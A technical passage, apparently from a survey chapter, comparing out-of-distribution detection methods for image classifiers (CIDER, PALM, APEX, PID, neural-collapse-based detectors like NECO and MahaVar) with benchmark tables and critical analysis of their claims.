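Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal brought contrastive training to outlier detection in *SSD* (2021). Their basic method, which uses no labels, trains the encoder contrastively, groups the training features with k-means, and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes. SSD+, the version with labels, and KNN+ both train with SupCon, but KNN+ scores inputs with Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour distance.

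Both detectors do far better than softmax confidence on an ordinary network. But in Ming and colleagues' comparison, the networks differed in training length as well as loss. The SupCon networks trained for 500 epochs, while the cross-entropy networks trained for 100 on CIFAR-10 and 200 on CIFAR-100.

### CIDER

Ming and colleagues argued that SupCon leaves the classes too close together for novelty detection. Their method, CIDER, gives each class an explicit prototype and adds a loss that pushes the prototypes apart. It starts from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a round Gaussian for vectors of length 1. The density of class c is

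p(z) = Z_d(κ) exp(κ μ_c · z)

where μ_c is the prototype, κ sets how tightly the class gathers around it, and Z_d(κ) makes the total probability 1. At κ = 0, the features spread evenly over the whole sphere.

If all classes have the same κ and are equally common, Z_d(κ) cancels when we compare them. With τ = 1/κ, the probability that z belongs to class c is exp(μ_c · z / τ) / Σ_j exp(μ_j · z / τ). The compactness loss is the average negative logarithm of this probability for the correct class y_i:

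L_comp = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(μ_{y_i} · z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(μ_j · z_i / τ) ]

This is the normalised softmax from earlier with scale s = 1/τ, except that the prototypes are not trained weights. Its denominator pushes each feature away from the other prototypes, so it produces some dispersion too.

Ming and colleagues set τ = 0.1, which corresponds to κ = 10. In 128 dimensions, a typical point from a von Mises–Fisher distribution with this κ lies about 85° from its prototype, so the classes would be very loose. CIDER's known test images, from CIFAR-10, lie 21° from their prototypes on average, which would require a κ of roughly 900. The trained features are therefore much more tightly clustered than the distribution that motivates the loss.

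The second loss acts on the prototypes:

L_dis = (1/C) Σ_i log [ (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(μ_i · μ_j / τ) ]

The exponential gives the closest pairs the most weight. If all ten prototypes are perpendicular, L_dis is 0. If two of them have a cosine of 0.8 and the rest stay perpendicular, each of those two contributes log[(e⁸ + 8)/9] ≈ 5.8 to the average, and the other eight contribute 0. So the loss penalises overlapping classes that an average cosine can miss. The full loss is L_dis + 2 L_comp.

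Like centre loss, CIDER adjusts its prototypes during training, in this case with a moving average. Each new feature z of class c updates the prototype by

μ_c ← normalise(α μ_c + (1 − α) z)

Ming and colleagues used α = 0.95 for CIFAR-10, so a feature's influence on the prototype halves about every 14 updates. For CIFAR-100 they used α = 0.5, so the last five features make up about 97% of the prototype. The dispersion loss can move the prototypes only by changing the encoder that produces the features being averaged. When gradient descent updated the prototypes directly, average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was about 5 points higher over three runs.

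At test time, CIDER uses the same nearest-neighbour score as KNN+, with k = 100 for CIFAR-10 and k = 300 for CIFAR-100. The next table shows Ming and colleagues' results, averaged over five novel sets: house numbers, textures and three collections of scenes (Places365, LSUN and iSUN).

| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
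| Softmax confidence | 57.67% | 90.86% | 83.57% | 75.27% |
| SSD+ | 14.56% | 97.38% | 67.16% | 85.90% |
| KNN+ | 13.66% | 97.22% | 60.22% | 86.14% |
| CIDER | 12.95% | 97.26% | 46.89% | 87.67% |

CIDER's improvement on CIFAR-100 also holds when Mahalanobis distance replaces the nearest-neighbour score. Its average FPR95 was then 44.39%, against 67.16% for SSD+, which uses the same distance. On CIFAR-10, the three contrastive methods are nearly tied.

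### What the angles show

Ming and colleagues also measured the geometry of their CIFAR-10 networks. In this table, the angular gap is how much farther, on average, novel inputs lie from the nearest prototype than known inputs do.

| Training loss | Dispersion | Known inputs to own prototype | Angular gap between known and novel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 67.17° | 24.53° | 12.04° |
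| SupCon | 75.50° | 22.08° | 29.86° |
| CIDER | 87.53° | 21.35° | 42.51° |

The classes became only about 3° tighter from the first row to the last, while dispersion rose by 20° and the gap more than tripled. With CIDER, the gap was smallest (31.41°) for CIFAR-100, the novel set most like the known one.

Ming and colleagues use an example to explain why moving classes apart helps a network reject unfamiliar inputs. A fox looks somewhat like a cat and somewhat like a dog, so its feature should fall between those two classes, and moving them apart leaves it farther from both. A feature midway between two prototypes lies at half the angle between them, which is 33.6° with cross-entropy and 43.8° with CIDER. Known inputs lie 24.5° and 21.4° from their own prototypes, respectively, so the fox is about 9° farther from the nearest prototype than a known input is with cross-entropy, and about 22°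 farther with CIDER.

The measured gap grew much more than that, to 42.5°. Adding it to the angle of the known inputs puts a typical novel input roughly 64° from the nearest CIDER prototype, well beyond the midpoint between two classes. The input could lie between more than two classes. If m prototypes all have a cosine of ρ with each other, their mean has a cosine of √((1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m) with each.

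| Point in the middle of | Cross-entropy | SupCon | CIDER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 prototypes | 33.6° | 37.8° | 43.8° |
| 3 prototypes | 39.7° | 45.0° | 53.0° |
| all 10 prototypes | 47.9° | 55.2° | 68.1° |

The same addition gives about 37° for cross-entropy and 52° for SupCon. By this rough calculation, a typical novel input lies between two or three classes with cross-entropy and about six with SupCon or CIDER. The input may also point partly in a direction perpendicular to every prototype, which would increase its angle to all of them. Greater dispersion can therefore account for most of the step from SupCon to CIDER, while the step from cross-entropy to SupCon also seems to involve a change in where novel inputs land.

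The argument for pushing classes apart depends on novel inputs falling between clusters. If the encoder places a fox 15° from the dog prototype, moving the cats away doesn't change that angle, and the detector still accepts the fox. This may be why CIDER's wider gap didn't raise AUROC on CIFAR-10, where SSD+ scored 97.38% and CIDER scored 97.26%. The average angle can grow because inputs that were already easy to reject move farther away.

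### Testing each loss separately

Ming and colleagues tested whether dispersion itself helps by training networks on CIFAR-100 with each loss alone and with both. The table shows AUROC for each set of novel inputs.

| Novel set | Compactness only | Dispersion only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places365 | 79.63% | 54.76% | 73.43% |
| LSUN | 85.75% | 69.81% | 96.33% |
| iSUN | 84.45% | 54.99% | 82.98% |
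| Textures | 87.21% | 44.26% | 90.42% |
| House numbers | 91.33% | 46.48% | 95.16% |
| Average | 85.67% | 54.06% | 87.67% |
| Classification accuracy | 75.19% | 2.03% | 75.35% |

Training with the dispersion loss alone gave accuracy barely above the 1% expected from random guessing. Adding it to the compactness loss raised average AUROC by 2 points, and Ming and colleagues conclude that dispersion is key to detection.

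The evidence for that is weaker than it appears from the average. AUROC rose by 10.6 points on LSUN but fell by 6.2 on Places365, although both are collections of scenes. Without LSUN, the average over the other four sets would have fallen slightly. Results also vary between training runs. Over three runs of the full method, the standard deviation of AUROC was 3.9 points on Places365 and 1.0 for the five-set average, so a difference of 2 points between single runs could partly be chance.

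### Spreading the centres without normalising the features

In *Deep Uniformly Distributed Centers on a Hypersphere for Open Set Recognition*, Cevikalp, Yavuz and Saribas (2023) agree that class centres should be spread out, but they object to putting the features on the sphere too. They argue that normalisation projects unknown inputs from the whole space onto the same surface as the known ones, where the two overlap. So they fix the length of the centres but not of the features. The loss penalises each feature's squared distance to its own centre, requires every other centre to be farther away by a margin, and adds a repulsion between centres that works like the force between electric charges. The detector uses ordinary Euclidean distance.

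Their drawing shows that the overlap can happen, but not how often. Müller and Hein's tests showed that the feature norm helps novelty detection in some networks and hinders it in others.

The centres that Cevikalp and colleagues' method learned on CIFAR-10 were unevenly spaced, although 512 dimensions have room for ten equally spaced points. Cars were closest to trucks, cats to dogs, and aeroplanes to ships. Cevikalp and colleagues see this as an advantage over fixed, equally spaced centres, because the distances reflect how similar the classes are. But it also makes the gaps between similar classes the smallest, so an unfamiliar animal that falls between the cats and the dogs has less room than the average dispersion suggests.

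### Several prototypes per class

A single prototype suits a class whose members all look alike. Suppose a class has two kinds of member, with features in two tight groups 80° apart. A single prototype would lie midway between them, 40° from each. A detector that measures the angle to the prototype must then accept everything within 40° to keep both groups, and it gives its best score to features near the midpoint, where the class has no members. With a prototype in each group, a limit of perhaps 15° would be enough.

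A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't have this problem at test time, but a training loss with one prototype per class still pulls both groups towards the middle. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that CIDER does not always pull images close to their prototype, and that some known CIFAR-100 images had a cosine near zero with their own prototype.

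Their method, PALM, gives every class six prototypes. For each batch, training proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the similarity between each feature and the six prototypes of its class.
2. Turn the similarities into weights that say how much of each input belongs to each prototype.
3. Keep the five largest weights for each input and set the sixth to zero.
4. Move each prototype slightly towards the weighted features, with a moving average as in CIDER but with α = 0.999.
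5. Update the encoder.

The second step has to prevent one prototype from taking every input. PALM uses the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which rescales the table of similarities until each input has the same total weight and each prototype receives an equal share. For example, if input A has similarities of 8 and 1 to two prototypes and input B has 4 and 2, both are closer to the first. After rescaling, two thirds of A's weight goes to the first prototype and two thirds of B's goes to the second, because B was only twice as similar to the first as to the second, while A was eight times as similar.

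The main loss is a weighted version of CIDER's compactness loss:

L = −log [ Σ_k w_k^y exp(p_k^y · z / τ) / Σ_c Σ_k w_k^c exp(p_k^c · z / τ) ]

Here p_k^c is the k-th prototype of class c, w_k^c is its weight for the input, and y is the correct class. Because the numerator is a sum, an input only needs to be close to some of its class's prototypes. A second loss pulls the prototypes of one class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

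With CIFAR-100 as the known set and the same five novel sets as before, Lu and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 93.82% for PALM and 89.34% for CIDER. Part of this difference comes from PALM's default score, Mahalanobis distance. With nearest neighbours instead, PALM reached 92.09%. Over three runs, the default version averaged 93.02%, with a standard deviation of 1.08 points. On CIFAR-10, PALM had a slightly higher AUROC than CIDER (97.57% against 97.26%) but a higher FPR95 (14.96% against 13.01%).

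The second loss, which pushes prototypes apart, made a modest difference. Without it, PALM still had an AUROC of 92.42% on CIFAR-100. The temperature τ mattered much more. AUROC was 93.82% at τ = 0.1, but 87.51% at 0.05 and 84.74% at 0.2. Both drops are larger than PALM's advantage over CIDER.

### Choosing the number of prototypes

Six prototypes may be too many for apples and too few for a more varied class. Two papers from Nanjing Normal University let the number differ between classes.

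In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that prototypes of different classes can nearly coincide. In a PALM network they trained on CIFAR-100, 55 of the 600 prototypes had a cosine above 0.99 (an angle under about 8°) with a prototype of another class. The classes involved were similar, such as leopard and tiger or rose and tulip.

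Their method, APEX, chooses the number of prototypes before training. It computes features of the training images with DINOv2, a large pretrained encoder, and fits Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of components to each class. It then picks the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

(number of parameters) × ln(number of images) − 2 ln(likelihood)

More components always fit the data better, and the first term charges for the extra parameters. The rest of the training follows PALM.

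APEX also changes the score. Peng, Zhou and colleagues object that PALM learns many prototypes and then ignores them at test time. They rate each prototype by how closely its inputs cluster around it and how far it lies from other classes, then combine these ratings into a confidence for each class. They divide the Mahalanobis distance to a class by 1 + 0.5 × confidence, so an input can lie farther from a class with high confidence and still be accepted.

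| Method, CIFAR-100 | Colliding prototypes | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PALM, six per class | 55 | 33.41% | 92.47% |
| Chosen numbers, assigned to the wrong classes | 18 | 30.81% | 92.41% |
| Chosen numbers | 0 | 30.10% | 92.60% |
| Chosen numbers and new score (APEX) | 0 | 29.32% | 92.91% |

Removing all the collisions raised AUROC by only 0.13 points, well within the standard deviation of 0.58 reported for APEX. Whether any collisions remain also depends on the cut-off, because the closest pair of prototypes from different classes was still only about 9° apart. Giving the chosen numbers to the wrong classes lowered AUROC by just 0.19 points, so there is little sign that matching them to the right classes matters. Lu and colleagues reported 93.82% for PALM, which is higher than both the PALM result in this comparison and APEX's own result.

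Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, change the number during training instead. Their method, PID, has two rules:

- **Birth.** If the features assigned to a prototype have more than twice the average variance for its class, PID splits the prototype in two along the direction in which those features vary most.
- **Death.** PID divides each prototype's distance to the nearest prototype of another class by its distance to the nearest one of its own class, with 1 minus the cosine as the distance. It removes the prototype if the ratio is too low, with a threshold of 2.5.

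The first rule ran from epoch 200 to 250 and brought the total to 726 prototypes. The second ran for the next 50 epochs and cut the total to 168, fewer than two per class on average. The rules can work against each other. Suppose a prototype represents an unusual group within a class, 0.5 away from the rest of that class and 0.9 from the nearest other class. Its ratio is 1.8, so the second rule removes it, even though classes are given several prototypes to represent such groups.

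PID reached an average AUROC of 93.93% on the five novel sets and an FPR95 of 25.27%, the lowest of these methods. Without either rule, the figures were 89.82% and 43.04%. But the result depends heavily on the exact threshold for birth, which was 2.0 times the average variance. FPR95 rose to 36.70% at 1.9 times and 38.56% at 2.1. Peng, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this setting needs precise tuning. Such a narrow peak is hard to explain as a true effect, and part of it may come from picking the best of several noisy results. Someone without examples of the novel inputs would also have no obvious way to find the right value.

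### Scenes and textures versus unseen objects

The five novel sets in these comparisons contain house numbers, textures and scenes, which differ from CIFAR-100 in much more than class. Both Lu and colleagues and Peng, Yu and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10, which is harder to reject because its small photographs of objects resemble those in CIFAR-100. The table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The PID row comes from Peng, Yu and colleagues, and the other rows come from Lu and colleagues.

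| Method | Average of the five novel sets | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 75.27% | 76.30% |
| SSD+ | 85.91% | 73.70% |
| KNN+ | 86.14% | 75.91% |
| CIDER | 89.34% | 73.30% |
| PALM | 93.82% | 72.28% |
| PID | 93.93% | 67.71% |

AUROC on the five sets rises by almost 19 points from the first row to the last, while on CIFAR-10 it falls by almost 9. Lu and colleagues emphasise PALM's average over four near-OOD sets, which is 81.76%, compared with 79.04% for KNN+. Nearly all of that advantage comes from one set of resized ImageNet pictures, where PALM scored 95.03% and KNN+ 84.91%. On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence from an ordinary cross-entropy network did better than every method that pushes the classes apart.

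## Neural collapse and how tight the clusters should be

Clusters also tighten without any of these losses if ordinary cross-entropy training continues for long enough. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the class means spread out evenly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They studied training after a network classifies practically every training image correctly, when the loss can still fall but the error can't. They trained 480 networks, using three architectures, seven image datasets and many learning rates. They then analysed the most accurate network for each pairing of architecture and dataset, and found that all of these moved towards the same arrangement.

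### The four properties

Let μ_c be the mean feature of class c and μ_G the mean of all the training features. As training continues, four things happen:

1. Variability collapse (NC1): the features of each class converge on μ_c, so the within-class covariance Σ_W shrinks to zero.
2. Simplex means (NC2): the centred means μ_c − μ_G approach equal lengths, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
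3. Self-duality (NC3): each class's weight vector w_c in the linear classifier lines up with μ_c − μ_G.
4. Nearest class centre (NC4): the network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

The arrangement in NC2 is the regular simplex from the previous section. Its full name is the simplex equiangular tight frame, and its standard version consists of the columns of

M = √(C/(C − 1)) (I − (1/C) 11ᵀ)

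where 1 is a vector of ones. Any rotation or rescaling of these points also counts.

With three classes, the points fit in a plane. We can put the centred means at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. By NC3, the weight vectors can be the same three vectors. A feature at (0.6, 0.3) then has logits of 0.60, −0.04 and −0.56, and its squared distances to the means are 0.25, 1.53 and 2.57. The class with the largest logit is also the nearest one. This always holds for a collapsed network, because

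‖z − μ_c‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖μ_c‖² − 2 z · μ_c

and the first two terms are the same for every class. NC4 therefore follows from NC2 and NC3.

Collapse doesn't give the classifier a way to abstain, so a detector still has to check the distance.

Subtracting μ_G also matters, because features that come out of a ReLU can form a simplex around their mean even though they are never more than 90° apart as seen from the origin. For example, the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are 90° apart as seen from the origin and 120° apart as seen from their mean. A cosine detector that doesn't centre the features works with the smaller angles.

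### Why long training produces clusters

For a given linear classifier, the loss on an image depends only on its feature and its label, so all images with the same label have the same best feature. Weight decay keeps this feature finite. If the encoder is flexible enough to map each training image to any point in feature space, it minimises the total loss by mapping all the images of a class to one point.

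The pressure continues after the network gets every label right. An image whose correct class has a probability of 90% has about ten times the loss of one at 99%, so images with lower probabilities receive most of the correction. The loss also explains the even spacing. Cross-entropy falls as the correct logit rises above the others, and when feature lengths are limited, a simplex gives every class the largest possible lead at the same time. Graf and colleagues' proof, described above, makes this argument precise.

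Most of the theory, like this argument, treats the features as free variables. More recent proofs cover actual networks. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites one showing that neural collapse occurs in wide networks trained with weight decay, and another showing that it is the global optimum for deep regularised ResNets and transformers.

These results describe the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images, and questions Papyan and colleagues' suggestion that collapse explains why networks generalise well. A novelty detector has to accept new images of known classes. If their features are more spread out than those of the training images, a threshold set on the training features will reject too many of them, so the threshold should be set using held-out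 images of known classes.

### Measuring collapse

The usual measure, also called NC1, compares the spread within classes to the spread between them:

NC1 = (1/C) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Σ_B is the covariance of the class means and † marks the pseudoinverse. A lower NC1 means more collapse. In the three-class example, NC1 is 0.33 if the features of each class have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, and 0.013 if the standard deviation is 0.1.

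The pseudoinverse is zero in every direction in which the class means don't differ. NC1 can therefore be close to zero while the features still vary a great deal in hundreds of those directions, including ones where a novel input might stand out.

### Detection and transfer in the same network

Haas and colleagues had linked the early collapse caused by feature normalisation to better detection, while Ray's centre-loss experiment hinted that tight clusters might do harm. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared how useful the same features are for detection and for learning new classes. To measure transfer to new classes, they froze the network, trained a small classifier on its features to recognise the classes in a novel dataset, and recorded the error. A low error means the features still distinguish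 classes the network never learned, such as unfamiliar species of bird.

Harun and colleagues used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 127,000 training images, as the known set and eight other datasets as novel ones. Across the layers of a VGG17, an older convolutional network, more collapsed layers tended to be better at detection (R = 0.77) and worse at transfer (R = −0.60).

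If one layer can't do both jobs well, a network could use two. Harun and colleagues built such a network from three parts:

- The encoder produces the features for transfer. An extra loss term keeps them diverse.
- The projector, placed after the encoder, consists of two layers with a ReLU between them. Its weights form simplexes and stay frozen during training, and its output has length 1. It is meant to bring about collapse.
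- An ordinary trainable classifier sits on top and produces the logits.

The extra loss term estimates entropy, a measure of how spread out the features are. If every class shrinks to a point, the entropy falls without limit. For a batch of N normalised features, the term is

L_reg = −(1/N) Σ_n log min_{i≠n} ‖ẑ_n − ẑ_i‖

so it pushes each feature away from its nearest neighbour. A feature 0.1 from its neighbour contributes 2.3 to the sum, and one 0.001 away contributes 6.9. The full loss is cross-entropy plus 0.05 times this term. Harun and colleagues also replaced batch normalisation in the convolutional encoders with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

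For detection they used the energy score, a smooth version of the largest logit:

S(x) = log Σ_k exp(s_k)

The table shows averages over the eight novel datasets.

| Network | NC1 | Detection FPR95 | Transfer error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG17, ordinary | 0.766 | 94.92% | 49.54% |
| VGG17, new encoder | 2.175 | 87.62% | 41.85% |
| VGG17, new projector | 0.393 | 65.10% | 66.36% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.110 | 97.40% | 49.42% |
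| ResNet-18, new encoder | 1.762 | 86.17% | 47.72% |
| ResNet-18, new projector | 0.341 | 69.70% | 63.08% |
| ViT-Tiny, ordinary | 2.467 | 90.17% | 52.68% |
| ViT-Tiny, new encoder | 5.769 | 90.89% | 52.63% |
| ViT-Tiny, new projector | 2.748 | 83.16% | 63.53% |

The complete method uses the projector for detection and the encoder for transfer. For VGG17, it cut FPR95 by 30 points and transfer error by 8 points, while accuracy on the known classes fell from 87.8% to 87.4%. In all three networks, the projector is more collapsed than the encoder, and it is better at detection but worse at transfer.

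### Does collapse cause the better detection?

Comparisons between the networks do not support a simple causal link between neural collapse and detection. The ordinary VGG17 is much more collapsed than the new encoder (0.766 against 2.175), yet it is worse at detecting novel inputs. The same is true of ResNet-18. In the small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, the new projector is slightly less collapsed than the ordinary network, but detection improved by 7 points.

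Harun and colleagues also trained many variants of the VGG17 method, mostly changing one component at a time. Here are ten of them, including the full method, from the most collapsed projector to the least.

| Variant | NC1 of projector | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier also frozen as a simplex | 0.088 | 69.49% |
| No entropy term | 0.260 | 67.46% |
| Projector twice as wide | 0.320 | 69.73% |
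| Batch normalisation in the encoder | 0.372 | 69.47% |
| Projector with one layer | 0.375 | 87.37% |
| Full method | 0.393 | 65.10% |
| Entropy term twice as strong | 0.428 | 65.87% |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 0.469 | 71.84% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00% |
| No normalisation of the output | 0.579 | 68.93% |

The correlation between these two columns is only about 0.07. The one-layer and two-layer projectors are almost equally collapsed, but their FPR95 differs by 22 points. By far the most collapsed variant performs worse than the full method. Something about having two frozen layers seems to matter a great deal, and NC1 doesn't measure it.

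The correlation across layers could instead be due to depth. Later layers are more collapsed, but they are also closer to the classifier and have had more processing.

None of these projectors is close to full collapse either, so the experiments compare clusters that are all loose, to varying degrees. If the class means formed a perfect simplex, an NC1 of 0.393 would mean that the typical spread within a class, in the directions that separate the classes, was about 63% of the distance from μ_G to a class mean.

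The score complicates the comparison further. Energy uses logits rather than distances, so the results don't directly test distance-based rejection. It also depends on both the length and direction of the feature in the ordinary network, but only on direction in the new one, because the projector's output always has length 1. The method therefore changes what the score measures, although removing the normalisation worsened the result by only 4 points.

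The baseline is also very weak. Random guessing gives an FPR95 of 95%, about the same as the ordinary VGG17, and the ordinary ResNet-18 did worse. Energy usually does better. *MahaVar* reports an average FPR95 of 70.24% for it on three standard ImageNet networks, though with different novel sets. Harun and colleagues trained all their models with label smoothing, which discourages large gaps between logits and may have weakened the energy score. Part of the 30-point gain could therefore be due to the unusually weak baseline.

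Even after the gain, the detector accepts about two thirds of the novel images. The average hides large differences between datasets.

| Novel set, VGG17 | Ordinary FPR95 | New FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers | 97.94% | 42.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.16% | 48.23% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 95.19% | 56.51% |
| Drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 96.02% | 60.85% |
| NINCO | 93.11% | 67.69% |
| STL-10 | 94.05% | 69.84% |
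| Pets | 87.33% | 76.32% |
| Aircraft | 98.59% | 99.04% |

Some of these apparent errors are correct, because the datasets overlap. ImageNet-100 and the pets dataset both include boxers and Chihuahuas. STL-10 has classes for dogs, cats and birds, all of which appear in ImageNet-100 as particular breeds or species. The aircraft result is harder to justify, though one known class is "wing", and ImageNet's pictures of wings mostly show aircraft.

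### New classes and new conditions

It makes sense that collapse would hurt transfer. If every bird in the training data belongs to one class, a fully collapsed encoder gives a robin and a heron the same feature, so no later classifier can tell them apart. In the variant with the frozen classifier, the projector had an NC1 of 0.088 and a transfer error of 84.37%. But NC1 isn't a reliable guide to transfer either. Training with squared error gave an encoder with nearly the same NC1 as the full method (2.267 against 2.175) but a transfer error of 59.56% instead of 41.85%.

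Bai, Ming and colleagues (2024) argue in *HYPO*, using a loss that closely resembles CIDER's, that compact clusters on the sphere improve "out-of-distribution generalization". This appears to contradict Harun and colleagues, but Harun and colleagues tested transfer to new classes, while Bai and colleagues tested covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the inputs change. For example, a network trained on photographs, paintings and sketches of dogs might be tested on a cartoon of a dog.

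For that task, discarding variation within a class can help. If training pulls photographs and sketches of dogs to the same prototype, the encoder learns to ignore style, and a cartoon dog is more likely to be mapped close to it too. Training may also discard the difference between a boxer and a Chihuahua, which does no harm when the task is to recognise dogs but makes the features less useful for identifying breeds later.

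Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on images with added Gaussian noise. Accuracy was 78.09% with cross-entropy and 85.21% with HYPO. On PACS, a dataset with seven classes in four styles, they trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. HYPO raised average accuracy from 85.5% to 88.0%. On a third benchmark, VLCS, the gain was less than one percentage point, and another method did better.

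Their theory rests on an earlier bound on the extra error under new conditions:

error ≤ O(V^(α²/(α + d)²))

V measures how much the features of a class differ between the training conditions, d is the number of feature dimensions and α is a positive constant. Bai and colleagues proved that V is small when features lie close to their prototypes, given enough data and a network that isn't too complex. But the exponent on V in the bound is tiny for realistic features. With α = 1 and d = 128, it is 0.00006, so reducing V from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the bound by less than 0.03%. The accuracy figures are much stronger evidence than the bound.

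HYPO's kind of invariance is partly desirable for novelty detection, because a classifier should usually accept the cartoon dog. But an encoder that has learned to ignore so much may no longer separate a dog from a fox, and these accuracy tests don't measure whether it does.

### Detectors that use the collapsed geometry

Several detectors take a trained network and look for departures from the collapsed arrangement. *NECO* starts from a proposed fifth property, that the class means become perpendicular to the mean of the novel features as training proceeds. The detector finds the main directions of variation in the training features, projects a new feature z onto them with a matrix P, and computes

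S(x) = ‖Pz‖ / ‖z‖

In a collapsed network, the class means span the main directions. A known input's features lie almost entirely within that span, so it scores near 1, while an input whose features are perpendicular to the span scores 0.

The evidence for the fifth property comes from a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and house numbers as novel data. In both networks, the average cosine between the class means and the novel mean stayed low late in training. But this result describes only the mean of the novel features, and a detector has to judge each feature separately. Suppose the class means lie in a horizontal plane and two novel features are (1, 0, 0.3) and (−1, 0, 0.3). Their mean, (0, 0, 0.3), is perpendicular to the plane, yet each feature scores 0.96.

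Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, plotted features from a CIFAR-10 network in three dimensions. Images of house numbers lay in almost the same subspace as the known classes, even after training with a standard loss on extra novel images. They therefore added a loss that penalises the cosine between those extra images' features and every class weight vector. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, this lowered average FPR95 to 29.58%, about 8 points below the standard loss alone. The result suggests that perpendicular features are useful, but that ordinary training doesn't reliably produce them.

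The NCI detector, from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, relies on NC3. The detector subtracts the global mean from a feature and measures how closely the result aligns with the weight vector of the predicted class. An optional filter adds the feature norm.

*MahaVar* extends Mahalanobis++, Müller and Hein's distance on normalised features. If d_c is the squared distance to class c, the score is

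S(x) = −min_c d_c + α Var_c[d_c]

A known input is close to one class and far from the others, so its distances to the classes vary a lot, while the distances of an input equally far from every class have no variance.

Under exact collapse, this variance turns out to measure the same thing as NECO. If all features have length 1 and the class means form a simplex of radius R around the origin, then with ordinary Euclidean distance

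Var_c[d_c] = 4R² ‖Pz‖² / (C − 1)

which is NECO's score squared, times a constant. The three-class example, with a third dimension added, shows what both can and can't detect.

| Normalised feature | Squared distances to the classes | Variance | NECO score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0), on a class mean | 0, 3, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1), perpendicular to all classes | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.87, 0), midway between two classes | 1, 1, 4 | 2 | 1 |

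Neither measure separates the third input from the first. Only the distance to the nearest class does, which is why MahaVar keeps that term.

The paper proves that known inputs always have higher variance than a novel input if the dot product of the novel input's feature with every class mean is below R(R − ε)/√(C − 1) in absolute value, where ε is the largest distance of a known feature from its class mean. Even with R = 1 and ε = 0, the novel feature must be within 19.5° of perpendicular to every class mean for ten classes, and within 1.8° for a thousand. The theorem therefore assumes a strong form of premise 2. A corollary drops this condition but assumes that known features deviate from their class means only within the class subspace. The paper's measurements confirm a weaker claim, that known inputs have a larger share of their feature in the class subspace on average than novel inputs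 do. This held in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many feature dimensions as classes.

The next table gives results from *MahaVar*. The ImageNet columns are averages over three networks and five novel sets, and the CIFAR columns are averages over six novel sets.

| Detector | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
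| Softmax confidence | 80.75% | 66.41% | 89.94% | 78.71% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.36% | 63.07% | 91.81% | 78.35% |
| NCI with filter | 85.17% | 57.43% | 90.38% | 81.38% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.75% | 47.42% | 90.80% | 82.75% |
| MahaVar | 88.64% | 44.74% | 91.12% | 83.80% |

The variance term adds about a point of AUROC. On its own it reached only 59.91% on ImageNet, so detection still depends mostly on distance to the nearest class. The gain was 1.2 points on networks with 2,048 and 1,024 feature dimensions but 0.3 on one with 768, which is consistent with the theory because 768 dimensions are too few for the means of a thousand classes to form a simplex. The weight α has to be tuned carefully, however. On the ResNet-50, raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 cut validation AUROC from 92.75% to 89.30%, and tuning it required a validation set of novel images.

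Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, argue that near-OOD inputs can't be expected to have perpendicular features, because they may well fall between known classes, like the third input in the example. They use the feature norm instead. In a collapsed network, all the class means are equally far from μ_G, and any point on the line between two of them is closer to μ_G. The midpoint is half as far away as the class means when there are three classes, and two thirds as far when there are ten. *BootOOD* therefore mixes the features of two known classes to make artificial novel ones, and trains the network to place these closer to μ_G.

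On near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of 92.40% when inputs were scored by feature norm, compared with 91.52% for NECO, whose results varied by several points between runs. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, the feature norm gave 43.09%, which is worse than guessing, so they switched to the entropy of the softmax probabilities and reached 83.09%. On ImageNet-200, softmax confidence (84.16%) also beat the norm (74.75%). Their training may well improve the network, but real novel inputs evidently don't always behave like mixtures of known classes.

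## Novel inputs that land inside known clusters

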